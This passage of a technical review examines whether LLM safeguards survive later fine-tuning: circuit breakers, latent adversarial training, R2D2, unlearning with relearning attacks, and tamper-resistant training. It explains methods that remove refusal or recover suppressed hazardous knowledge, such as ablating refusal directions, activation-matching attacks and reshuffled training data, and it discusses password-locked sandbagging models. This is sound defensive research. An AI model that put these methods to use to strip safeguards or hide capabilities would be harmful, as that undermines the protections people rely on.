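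### A circuit-broken model that resisted fine-tuning

The best evidence that rerouting can be hard to undo comes from research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) trained models to answer school science questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. They then looked for ways to recover the correct answers without the password.

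Their main tool, grafting, changes an activation $h$ along one unit direction $v$:

$$h' = h-(h\cdot v)\,v+t^{*}v$$

Here $v$ points from the locked state to the unlocked one, and $t^{*}$ is the average position along $v$ when the model has the password. The edit is the same for every question, so it can't supply an answer that the model hasn't computed. On a locked version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, grafting closed about 98% of the accuracy gap between the locked and unlocked states, and fine-tuning closed all of it.

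Le and colleagues then added representation rerouting to the locked model. Grafting now recovered −11% of the gap, so it made the model slightly worse. No other intervention in the main comparison, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19%. More elaborate fixed edits did no better. One linear map reproduced the unlocked activations with an error of only 0.14, and 0.01 along the direction that controlled the original lock, but it recovered essentially none of the accuracy.

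The model still had the ability, since its accuracy with the password stayed within 0.04 of its ceiling while the adapter was active. Removing the adapter restored the simpler lock, but this is little evidence about the defence, because removing a LoRA adapter always restores the original weights. It does show that fine-tuning could in principle have succeeded, since a weight change that cancels the rerouting always exists, but the attack failed to find it.

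Le and colleagues argue that the fixed edits fail because the rerouting adapter acts each time the model processes text, so later layers break the activations again after an edit repairs them. Another explanation is that rerouting stops the model from working out the answer. Much of an activation is common to all questions, and the small part that the linear map failed to reproduce may be what distinguishes one answer from another. Edits made above the adapter's last layer would help separate these explanations, since the adapter could not break the activations again after that point.

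A second circuit-broken model, from the team behind an earlier benchmark, behaved differently. Grafting recovered 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues looked only at the model's preferred answer option. But the model's text was often incoherent, and grafting recovered only 35% of the gap when answers had to be coherent. This model evidently still worked out many of the answers, and rerouting mainly damaged its ability to write. The same defence can apparently interfere at different stages in different models.

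### Why fine-tuning succeeds elsewhere

Other researchers have had little trouble overcoming circuit breakers with fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues included released circuit-breaker weights among the models they broke, and the circuit breakers in *HARC* eventually failed too. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is a closer comparison with the password experiment because it also used multiple-choice questions. It applied rerouting to hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which lowered accuracy from 70% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The best prompt-based attack raised accuracy only to 28%, but the best attack on the model's weights or activations raised it to 66%. The latter recovered about 91% of the lost accuracy, compared with at most 19% in the password experiment.

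The question format therefore can't explain the difference, but the task might. The model that Le and colleagues attacked had rerouting on top of a password lock, so the attack had to undo both. Cancelling only the rerouting would have restored the locked behavior. Each may be easy to remove alone, as fine-tuning showed for the plain lock, but hard to remove together if the model's answers don't improve until both are gone, because training would then have little early progress to build on. The model was also much smaller than Llama, and it had to treat the same question differently depending on a password, which may have produced a different kind of trigger from one based on dangerous subject matter.

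The *attack budget* is harder to judge because Le and colleagues do not report how many steps or examples they used to fine-tune the circuit-broken model. A large budget is not always necessary, since Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. The choice of settings may matter more than the length of the attack, and a single failed configuration is weak evidence that a defence is strong. Hossain and colleagues searched over 40 configurations for each attack on each model.

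Fine-tuning on harmless text can undo circuit breakers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used circuit breakers to suppress knowledge related to biological threats in 6.9-billion-parameter models, then fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The circuit breakers quickly stopped working. As a control, the researchers gave the same fine-tuning to models whose pretraining data they had filtered to remove most of the relevant biology. Those models' knowledge of biological threats did not improve, so the articles can't have taught the missing facts.

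WikiText contained no examples of the suppressed answers, so nothing in it directly trained the model to produce them in a new way. It seems more likely that general changes to the weights weakened the rerouting or stopped the trigger from working. In another experiment, models with circuit breakers often failed to answer biology questions before fine-tuning, even when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. This suggests that rerouting disrupted the model's handling of the subject and didn't just block access to stored facts.

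*Access to the adapter* is the least convincing explanation. An attacker who receives the adapter as a separate file can delete it. If the developer has merged it into the weights, the attacker has to find the opposite change by training, which sounds much harder. But O'Brien and colleagues used both full fine-tuning and new LoRA adapters, and their attacks worked without directly removing the original adapter. Access could still matter if an attack trains only a few matrices and leaves the rerouting adapter fixed, because the attack may then have too little freedom to cancel the adapter's effect.

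The extra lock and a poorly tuned attack are both plausible explanations, and the experiments can't distinguish between them. Running a search like that of Hossain and colleagues on the circuit-broken password model would test whether the attack was poorly tuned. If an attack then succeeded, researchers could see what it had changed by tracking both the original directions and newly estimated ones, as Asif and Amiri do, provided they had also measured the model before rerouting.

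### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) also works on activations, but it does not tell the model where they should go. At each step, the procedure searches for a small disturbance δ that makes the model misbehave when added to the activations at some layer. It then updates the weights so that the model behaves well despite the disturbance:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(\theta;\,x,\,y,\,h^{(l)}+\delta\big)\Big]$$

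Here $y$ is the desired answer and ε limits the size of the disturbance. Researchers hope that a model trained against many internal disturbances will also withstand prompts that nobody thought to include in training.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that latent adversarial training (LAT) concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama-2-7B-Chat. One might have expected it to spread refusal over many directions, so that no single disturbance could switch it off. They disturbed the residual stream at layer 4 during training, then used 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to find the axes that best accounted for the differences in activations. The top two axes explained about 74% of the variation after LAT, compared with 54% in the original chat model and 49% in a version trained against disturbances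 to its input embeddings. Most of the increase came from the second axis, whose share rose from about 5% to 20%.

When Abbas and colleagues next removed each model's own refusal direction, the LAT model refused 17% of harmful requests, the original chat model 20%, and the embedding-trained model 38%. They conclude that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to an attack based on its own activations. The comparison with the embedding-trained model supports this, but the confidence intervals for the LAT and original models overlap. A clearer finding is that the LAT model's direction was the most effective against all three models. LAT seems to have made refusal easier to capture with a single vector. Refusal also stayed in roughly the same place, since layer 14 remained the best for removing it in every version.

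A compact refusal direction is easy to edit out, but it could be either easier or harder to disrupt by fine-tuning. Abbas and colleagues did not test this, since they did not fine-tune their models afterwards. In behavioural tests, LAT has not reliably protected models. Hossain and colleagues broke the released LAT model, among other models, and training on WikiText also undid the protection in the versions that O'Brien and colleagues had trained with both circuit breakers and LAT.

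### Adversarial fine-tuning as a defence

*Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) records in unusual detail how refusal changes during training. The fine-tuning in the title is a defence called R2D2, not an attack. R2D2 keeps a pool of harmful prompts, repeatedly uses an automated search to make them better at defeating refusal, and trains the model to refuse them. It trains on outputs and has no loss on activations, so it belongs in this section only because Lan and colleagues measured its internal effects.

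They trained Mistral-7B with R2D2 and compared it with a version given ordinary instruction tuning. At several checkpoints, they looked for the direction that best controlled refusal without changing the model's answers to safe prompts too much. The table shows the R2D2 model across checkpoints. The first attack column uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts, and the second uses prompts newly optimised for each checkpoint.

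| Training step | Fixed attack succeeds | Fresh attack succeeds | Safe prompts refused | Layer of best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 23 |
| 100 | 0% | – | 100% | 24 |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 0 |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 0 |

The early model was robust because it refused everything, including safe prompts that resembled dangerous ones. As it became more useful, it also became easier to attack, and the best direction jumped from a late layer to the first one. The jump doesn't explain the loss of robustness, because in the ordinary model the best direction had already moved to an early layer by step 50, and the fixed attack succeeded 50–64% of the time at every checkpoint.

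The amount of rotation was no better a guide to robustness. By step 500, the main refusal-related directions had turned by up to 43 degrees in the R2D2 model and 53 degrees in the ordinary one, each measured from its own early checkpoint. The directions had turned only somewhat further in the ordinary model, but it was far less robust throughout.

Lan and colleagues also removed the top three directions from the R2D2 model at step 500. This cut the success rate of the fixed attack from 25% to zero and raised refusals of safe prompts from 23% to 97%. In the chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied, removing the refusal direction had the opposite effect. Lan and colleagues describe the directions as controlling refusal in a way that is closely tied to usefulness. Removing them at layer 0 may destroy information the model needs to recognise a safe request, and a model trained so heavily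 to refuse may refuse any request it cannot recognise as safe. If so, the jump to layer 0 would not mean that refusal itself had moved there.

Lan and colleagues found that attacks became more successful again during R2D2 training itself, so their checkpoints show how a robust model can lose its robustness without anyone trying to remove it. They did not follow R2D2 with harmful fine-tuning, which might reverse the same changes or cause different ones.

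## Unlearning and the return of suppressed knowledge

A model that refuses a dangerous question may still contain the answer. Unlearning aims to remove that knowledge so that a fine-tuning attack cannot recover it. Most unlearning methods leave much of the knowledge in the weights, and a short round of fine-tuning makes it usable again.

Unlearning also provides some of the most direct evidence for restoration, because two research groups measured activations before unlearning, after unlearning, and after relearning. Both found that relearning often moved activations most of the way back to their original values. The exceptions depend on how strongly unlearning changed the model and in which directions.

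### How three unlearning methods work

Developers usually start with two collections of text, a forget set with the content to remove and a retain set with content to keep. Ideally, they would train a new model from scratch without the forget set. That costs too much for a large model, so they adjust the existing one instead.

*Gradient ascent* runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set. It minimises the log-probability of the unwanted answers:

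$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

This loss has no lower limit. Cutting an answer's probability from 1% to 0.1% lowers the loss by 2.3, and cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers it by another 2.3. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability long after the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that this soon makes a model produce gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

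Their alternative, *negative preference optimisation* (NPO), is DPO without the preferred answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Negative preference optimization (NPO) updates the model in the same direction as gradient ascent for each example, but scales the update by a weight that shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. If ρ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model (the model before unlearning), the weight is 2ρ^β/(1 + ρ^β). With β = 1, the weight starts at 1 and falls to about 0.02 once the answer is 100 times less likely, so training almost stops for that example. As β approaches 0, the weight stays close to 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues tested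 NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 invented authors, and found that it could make a model forget half of the data with reasonable results, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) acts on activations. It comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, who also wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions test knowledge that is related to weapons but not dangerous enough to keep secret. RMU's forgetting loss is

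$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{forget}}}\Big[\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $h(t)$ is the activation for token $t$, $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ sets how far along it the activation should go. A second loss keeps activations on the retain set close to their original values. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes RMU as disturbing activations within a small window of MLP layers.

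Gradient ascent and NPO make the answers less likely without specifying how the model's internals should change. RMU pushes the model's activations on all hazardous text toward the same target. The paper that introduced RMU reported that neither linear probes nor adversarial attacks could recover the unlearned knowledge. But a probe reads only activations, and a fact can remain in the weights without appearing in the activations.

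### Testing for knowledge the attack did not teach

*BLADE* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on the forget set and found that this weakened two newer unlearning methods, BLADE and PDU. The unlearning did not last, but this doesn't show whether the models still stored the facts or relearned them during fine-tuning.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates the two. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another, split them into sets T and V, and unlearn both. They then fine-tune the model on T alone and test it on V. Since the fine-tuning data contain no facts from V, any that come back must have survived the unlearning.

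Their strict standard for deletion requires the unlearned weights and the correct answer to have zero mutual information, so that an attacker with the weights can learn nothing about the answer from them. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should look no different.

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and three kinds of fact from pretraining: dates of 20th-century events, MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They unlearned the facts with RMU, with gradient ascent plus ordinary training on the retain set, and by training on wrong answers. T had 628 questions and V had 157. After training on T, every unlearned model reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on V. (They gave the original model the same extra training, and this figure covers only unlearning that cost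 at most 5% of accuracy on the retain set.)

The 88% figure compares raw accuracies, but guessing among four options gives 25%. If the original model scored 60%, the unlearned model would score about 53%, which is 79% of the original's advantage over guessing, so most of the knowledge would still have survived. Accuracy on V was still high after retraining even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the historical dates so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%.

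A likely explanation is that unlearning taught the models a general habit of not answering such questions correctly, and that training on T broke the habit for V as well. Alternatively, training on T may have made the models better at multiple-choice tests. Deeb and Roger checked for this using invented birthdays. A model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T, not far above chance.

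That control is incomplete for WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, so training on T could raise the score on V by teaching the models to pick the longest answer, even with overlapping questions removed. The historical dates questions don't have this problem because every answer is a year, and the models recovered at least 88% of their accuracy there too.

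When Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then used unlearning to try to remove them, RMU again left most of them recoverable, but with the other two methods the model recovered less than 35% of its original accuracy. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, this would be close to guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which first teach a model invented facts, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

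To check whether their test could detect hidden facts, they built a model that had to contain them. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of questions correctly. Then they froze those layers and trained only the second half to unlearn the birthdays. Accuracy fell to 35%, and training on T quickly brought it back to 83%.

The test can still miss stored knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, learning to access T might not help with V. Recovery on V is therefore good evidence that knowledge survived, but a lack of recovery is weaker evidence that it is gone.

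*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that models tended to recover content they had been trained to forget when they were fine-tuned on harmless text that did not include it. The study identifies similarity in syntax, or sentence structure, as a cause. The recovery resembles the failure of circuit breakers after training on Wikipedia articles.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Deeb and Roger measured models' answers but not their activations. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of original, unlearned and relearned models. They classify forgetting by whether relearning can reverse it and whether it is catastrophic, meaning that it also damages knowledge the model should keep. The ideal is forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

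Their main tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. They measured the angle between the leading direction before and after training, and how far the average activation moved in the plane of the original model's top two directions. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the shifts along those directions at layer $l$, the mean PCA distance over $L$ layers is

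$$d=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sqrt{\Delta_{l,1}^2+\Delta_{l,2}^2}$$

They also used CKA and a Fisher-information measure of sensitivity to each weight.

A single unlearning request changed little inside Yi-6B, an open model. The leading directions and CKA stayed close to their original values, and the Fisher values shifted only slightly. Relearning brought accuracy on the forget set back to within about four points of the original. We can learn little from the high CKA after relearning, because unlearning had barely moved the activations.

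A sequence of 100 requests had a much larger effect. The table shows the results for gradient ascent at three learning rates. In each cell, the first number is for the unlearned model and the second is for that model after relearning on the forget set. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy | Mean PCA distance from original |
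|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% | 133.2 → 104.6 |

All three unlearned models had collapsed, and accuracy alone gave little indication of which would recover. The PCA distance was a better indicator. At the middle learning rate, relearning removed 88% of the distance, which closely resembles restoration. At the highest rate, it removed only 21%, and the model did not recover. CKA and Fisher information also recovered after mild unlearning but not after the most aggressive unlearning.

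Recovery also depended on the number of unlearning requests. In a maths experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, gradient ascent at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ cut accuracy on GSM8K from 80.1% to zero after either 6 or 100 requests. Relearning restored accuracy to 77.8% after 6 requests but left it at zero after 100. Xu and colleagues explain this with a simple model of the network, in which small weight changes near the output can ruin the answers without disturbing earlier layers, while large changes across many layers compound one another.

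"Irreversible" here means a model did not recover after limited training on no more data than the forget set contained. It doesn't mean the model had cleanly lost the target knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found the same problem in versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned WMDP material. A relearning attack raised accuracy by 27 percentage points after RMU and by 30 after a variant called Adaptive-RMU. Some other versions recovered little, but only because their general behaviour had already collapsed.

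The attack in the table used the forget set itself, a weakness that Deeb and Roger's test avoids. Some of the relearned models scored higher than the original, which suggests that they learned something from the attack. Xu and colleagues propose that unlearning followed by relearning strengthens useful features, but extra training on the same text is a simpler explanation.

Their experiments with other training data are more informative. They used gradient ascent to reduce Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set to 0%, which left the model at a PCA distance of 31.7, and then retrained it on different kinds of text. With as much text as the forget set contained, unrelated data raised accuracy to 65.7% and cut the distance to 9.1. Retain-set data gave 75.9% and 7.5, and the forget set itself gave 79.2% and 2.2. With a tenth as much text, only the forget set helped. Accuracy on a similar collapsed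 model was still 0.03% or less with paraphrased prompts, a jailbreak, worked examples in the prompt, or weights rounded to lower precision.

Unrelated data can't have taught the model the forget set, so much of what the model recovered must have survived unlearning. But it may not have been specific knowledge of the forget set, which consisted of arXiv abstracts and GitHub code. A model can predict a lot of such text from a general grasp of English and programming. Gradient ascent had destroyed that ability too, and training on unrelated text could have helped restore it.

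The three unlearning methods also moved activations differently. At the middle learning rate, gradient ascent shifted them nearly as far on the retain set (8.8) as on the forget set (11.5). RMU was more selective, shifting them by 3.8 on the retain set and 10.7 on the forget set. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-14B, NPO moved activations on the forget set less than half as far as gradient ascent, but left accuracy on that set much higher (75.3% compared with 48.4%).

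Relearning did not always reverse these shifts. After RMU at the highest learning rate, relearning raised forget-set accuracy from 2.3% to 45.5%, but the PCA distance fell only from 40.3 to 33.4. The model regained much of its behaviour while its activations stayed far from their original values. Later layers may have learned a new computation that uses the displaced activations. However, the PCA distance tracks only the average activation in two dimensions, so it could have missed a return along other directions.

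Xu and colleagues also found one candidate for permanent, targeted forgetting. They combined gradient ascent with WAGLE, a method that updates only the most influential weights. This cut Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. But accuracy on the retain set also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%, so the forgetting was not very precise. Training on unrelated data is also a weak attack. In the main experiments, training on a tenth of the forget set was enough to recover most of the lost accuracy.

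### Why relearning is so fast

The best explanation so far comes from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They argue that unlearning mostly changes the directions that are easiest to change back. They ran PCA on the MLP outputs of Llama-3.1-8B for the forget set, then measured how much unlearning and relearning moved the activations along every direction. If $h_o$ and $h_u$ are the original and unlearned activations, the share of the unlearning change along direction $v_k$ is

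$$\text{Change}_k=\frac{|(h_u-h_o)\cdot v_k|}{\sum_j |(h_u-h_o)\cdot v_j|}$$

They used the recovery ratio for the return journey, with the model before unlearning as the reference.

A few directions accounted for most of the variation in the activations. Unlearning by gradient ascent changed these high-variance directions most, and relearning often reversed over 90% of that change. Low-variance directions changed less and recovered less. Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern with NPO and RMU, with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, and with forget sets of different sizes.

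A model of the training process shows why this might happen. Let δ be the part of the unlearning change that remains along a direction with variance σ². Suppose relearning removes it at a rate proportional both to σ² and to what is left:

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}=-c\,\sigma^2\delta$$

The constant $c$ is the same for every direction. After $T_r$ relearning steps, the remaining change is $\delta(0)\exp(-c\sigma^2T_r)$, so the recovery ratio is

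$$R \approx 1-\exp(-c\,\sigma^2\,T_r)$$

After 10 steps, a direction with cσ² = 0.5 recovers 99.3% of the way, while one with a hundredth of the variance, cσ² = 0.005, recovers only 4.9%. The second direction recovers more slowly but is not permanently safe, since it would reach 99.3% after 1,000 steps.

Xiao and colleagues give a second reason why low-variance directions might resist for longer. High-variance directions tend to carry what texts on a topic have in common, so the training signals from different examples add up. Low-variance directions carry details of individual examples, which largely cancel out. If ρ is the share of the variation along a direction that examples on the same topic have in common, the ratio of signal to noise in a batch of $B$ examples is about

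$$\sqrt{\frac{B\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

With 16 examples, this is 12 when ρ = 0.9 and only 0.4 when ρ = 0.01.

This could explain how training on T brings back V. If ordinary unlearning mainly disturbs what the facts have in common, the details of each fact remain in place. The attacker then needs to repair only the common part, and can do so by training on any sample of similar facts.

### How far to trust the theorem

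The theory relies on three simplifications. It assumes that activations change linearly with the weights, as they would in an infinitely wide network or after very small updates. Xiao and colleagues' attacks ran for up to 100 passes through the data, so their updates may not have been small. The theory also assumes that an update from one example shifts the activations for every other example in the same way, which leaves out what makes unlearning selective. Finally, it assumes that the attacker's data vary along the same main directions as the forget set.

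The derivation also has a gap. The proof shows that relearning gradients are largest along high-variance directions, but not that they point back towards the original values or shrink in proportion to the remaining change. Xiao and colleagues state both claims without deriving them. Their formula is therefore best read as a plausible account of the measurements, which do not depend on it.

It also predicts that unlearning should last longer if it acts on low-variance directions. To test this, Xiao and colleagues developed minor component unlearning (MCU), which removes the average activation and the highest-variance directions before computing the unlearning loss. They mostly applied it to MLP Breaking, a method that pushes MLP outputs on the forget set to right angles with their original values, much as circuit breakers do.

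They combined MCU with CIR, an earlier technique that filters the dominant directions out of the weight updates. The table gives results for WMDP's cybersecurity questions under Deeb and Roger's test. It also includes SAM, which trains the model toward weights where small changes have little effect on the loss.

| Method | MMLU | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy on V after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
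| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% (no unlearning) | – |
| Gradient ascent | 61.3% | 25.1% | 57.0% |
| NPO | 60.6% | 23.9% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3% | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 65.3% | 26.2% | 28.5% |

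Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all failed almost completely to prevent relearning. The strongest version with MCU recovered only 5.7 points of accuracy and kept nearly all of the model's general knowledge. But MCU itself contributed little, lowering relearned accuracy by less than one point when added to RMU and by about four when added to MLP Breaking, while CIR lowered it by almost 19. CIR did not come from the theory, though its success is compatible with it because CIR also steers unlearning away from dominant directions.

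SAM did even better than MCU here, although Xiao and colleagues describe its benefits as limited. It did worse on WMDP's biology questions and on the historical dates. The cybersecurity dataset had only 203 questions, a fifth of them in V, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

A more direct test of the theory varied which directions were removed from the loss. With MLP Breaking and CIR, removing the 32 highest-variance directions gave a relearned accuracy of 31.6%, compared with 36.9% for 32 from the middle of the ranking and 37.6% for 32 random ones. High-variance directions seem to be the weak point, at least for this combination of methods.

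### Could an attacker adapt?

If a defence relies on slow recovery along some directions, an attacker can target those directions. Xiao and colleagues tried one such attack, which assumes that the attacker also has the original model. They trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original's MLP activations on T, then tested it on V.

After unlearning with gradient ascent, this attack raised accuracy from 25.2% to 58.6%, slightly above the original model's score. Because the attack rewarded the model only for matching activations, not for giving correct answers, the result is unusually good evidence that restoring representations is enough to bring back knowledge. The high recovery ratios suggest that ordinary relearning after gradient ascent often works this way too, though the attack does not show that relearning always does.

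MLP Breaking with CIR was harder to reverse, with a rise from 19.1% to 35.8%. Adding MCU limited the rise to 2.9 points, from 25.8% to 28.7%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the attacker could rebuild what the facts had in common but not the details of the facts in V.

This attack was supposed to be stronger than ordinary relearning, but it recovered slightly less from both of these defended models. It is also unrealistic, because someone who has the original model has no need to attack the unlearned one. An attacker without the original model might train for longer, use more varied data, or give low-variance directions more weight. By the theory's formula, a direction with a hundredth of the variance takes only a hundred times as many steps.

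### Models that never learned the facts

If unlearning only hides knowledge, a model that never learned it should respond differently to the same attack. O'Brien and colleagues' circuit-breaker experiments offer a good test because they included models trained on filtered data as a control. The researchers trained these models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of two filters dropped any document with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests.

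O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models still resisted the attack after 10,000 steps, while earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred. The comparison supports the view that fast recovery depends on stored knowledge, because the attack had to teach the filtered models facts that were only suppressed in the other models.

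The comparison is inexact because O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breakers, not with gradient ascent, NPO or RMU. Filtering also removed much related biology, and a model without that background may learn new facts more slowly than one that has lost only the dangerous ones. 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle for a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be harder to obtain than computing time.

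No one seems to have compared the activations of models trained on filtered data with those of unlearned models. O'Brien and colleagues have released matching filtered and unfiltered models, which would make this comparison possible. If unlearning deleted knowledge, it should make the unfiltered model more like the filtered one, and the two should then relearn the knowledge about equally slowly.

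A model that lacks knowledge can still use information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats. Adding circuit breakers blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

Filtering training data also seems to work better for keeping out specific facts than for preventing unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from another project that had filtered toxic and other harmful text out of the training data, and found that these models were not consistently harder to break by fine-tuning. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be toxic or willing to help with a harmful request without precise knowledge. An attack on refusal may therefore succeed even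 when the model has no earlier harmful behaviour to restore.

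## Training meant to withstand later fine-tuning

Developers who release a model's weights cannot stop other people from training it further. Tamper-resistance training is meant to protect the model against harmful fine-tuning. TAR simulates such fine-tuning during training to make it ineffective, representation noising (RepNoise) is meant to erase what the fine-tuning would recover, and SEAM is meant to make the fine-tuning ruin the model.

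All three defences fail under some attacks. If each fails in the way its design suggests, the attacked models should differ considerably from one another inside. But most tests have recorded only outputs, and none of the internal measurements discussed here clearly comes from a model whose defence had been broken by fine-tuning.

### TAR: rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built TAR as a loop inside a loop. The inner loop takes a copy of the current model and fine-tunes it on harmful data for up to 64 steps. The outer loop checks the copy at several points along the way, adjusts the original model so that the next copy should hold up better, and throws the old copy away. The objective is

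$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. The first loss is low when the attacked copy is still safe. The second preserves the model's predictions and activations on harmless text, and the two λ's set the balance.

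An exact gradient would require working backwards through every step of the simulated attack, which is too computationally demanding for a large model. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift, so that attack(θ) = θ + Δ. If increasing some weight would make the attacked copy safer, TAR increases the same weight in the original. This approximation ignores that changing the original weights would also change Δ.

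The choice of safety loss mattered a lot. An earlier approach tried to raise the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this for hazardous knowledge, the model learned to make the loss very high for the first few simulated steps, but it then fell again. They got better results by rewarding high entropy, so that the attacked copy spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary at every step. For refusal, they used the DPO loss, so that the attacked copy should still prefer a refusal to a harmful answer.

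Neither loss constrains the model's activations on harmful text. The knowledge version starts from a safeguard that pushes those activations towards random vectors, but the rehearsals measure only outputs. An attacker should therefore find the outputs hard to improve, but the underlying representations could take almost any form.

### A long plateau

When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on biosecurity text, its loss on that text stayed at 7 or above for all 1,000 steps. At a loss of 7, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.1%. For roughly the first 200 steps, its predictions were close to uniform over the vocabulary, as the training objective was designed to make them. A model protected by an ordinary unlearning method recovered in under 20 steps.

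A model in this state has practically stopped producing language on the subject. Tamirisa and colleagues note that when TAR kept hazardous knowledge suppressed after an attack, the attacked model also did badly on unrelated subjects. A version trained without the initial safeguard averaged 47.3% accuracy on biosecurity questions before the attacks and 35.5% after them, although the attacks were meant to raise its accuracy. TAR may therefore work partly by making harmful fine-tuning damage the model, which is SEAM's stated aim. Harmless fine-tuning on economics texts didn't have this effect. It raised the model's economics score by five percentage points and barely changed its biosecurity score.

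TAR's protection depended on which attacks were simulated during training. Longer simulated attacks produced longer plateaus. When the simulations did not include attacks that began with harmless text and then moved to hazardous text, an attack of this kind raised biosecurity accuracy to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version to the simulations, much longer attacks of the same kind reached only 29.7%, not far above guessing.

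### The same attack in a different order

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such results depend on details of the evaluation. According to the summary in *One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), a safeguard that survives one fine-tuning run may fail after a small change to the data, the way it is shuffled, the training software, the learning-rate schedule or the prompt format.

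Changing the order of the examples was enough to defeat TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced their earlier, more favourable results to a data-loading tool that had overridden their random seeds, so their test attacks had reused orders already used in training. After fixing the fault, they repeated one attack five times with different orders. All five runs stayed on the plateau for 500 steps, then began to diverge.

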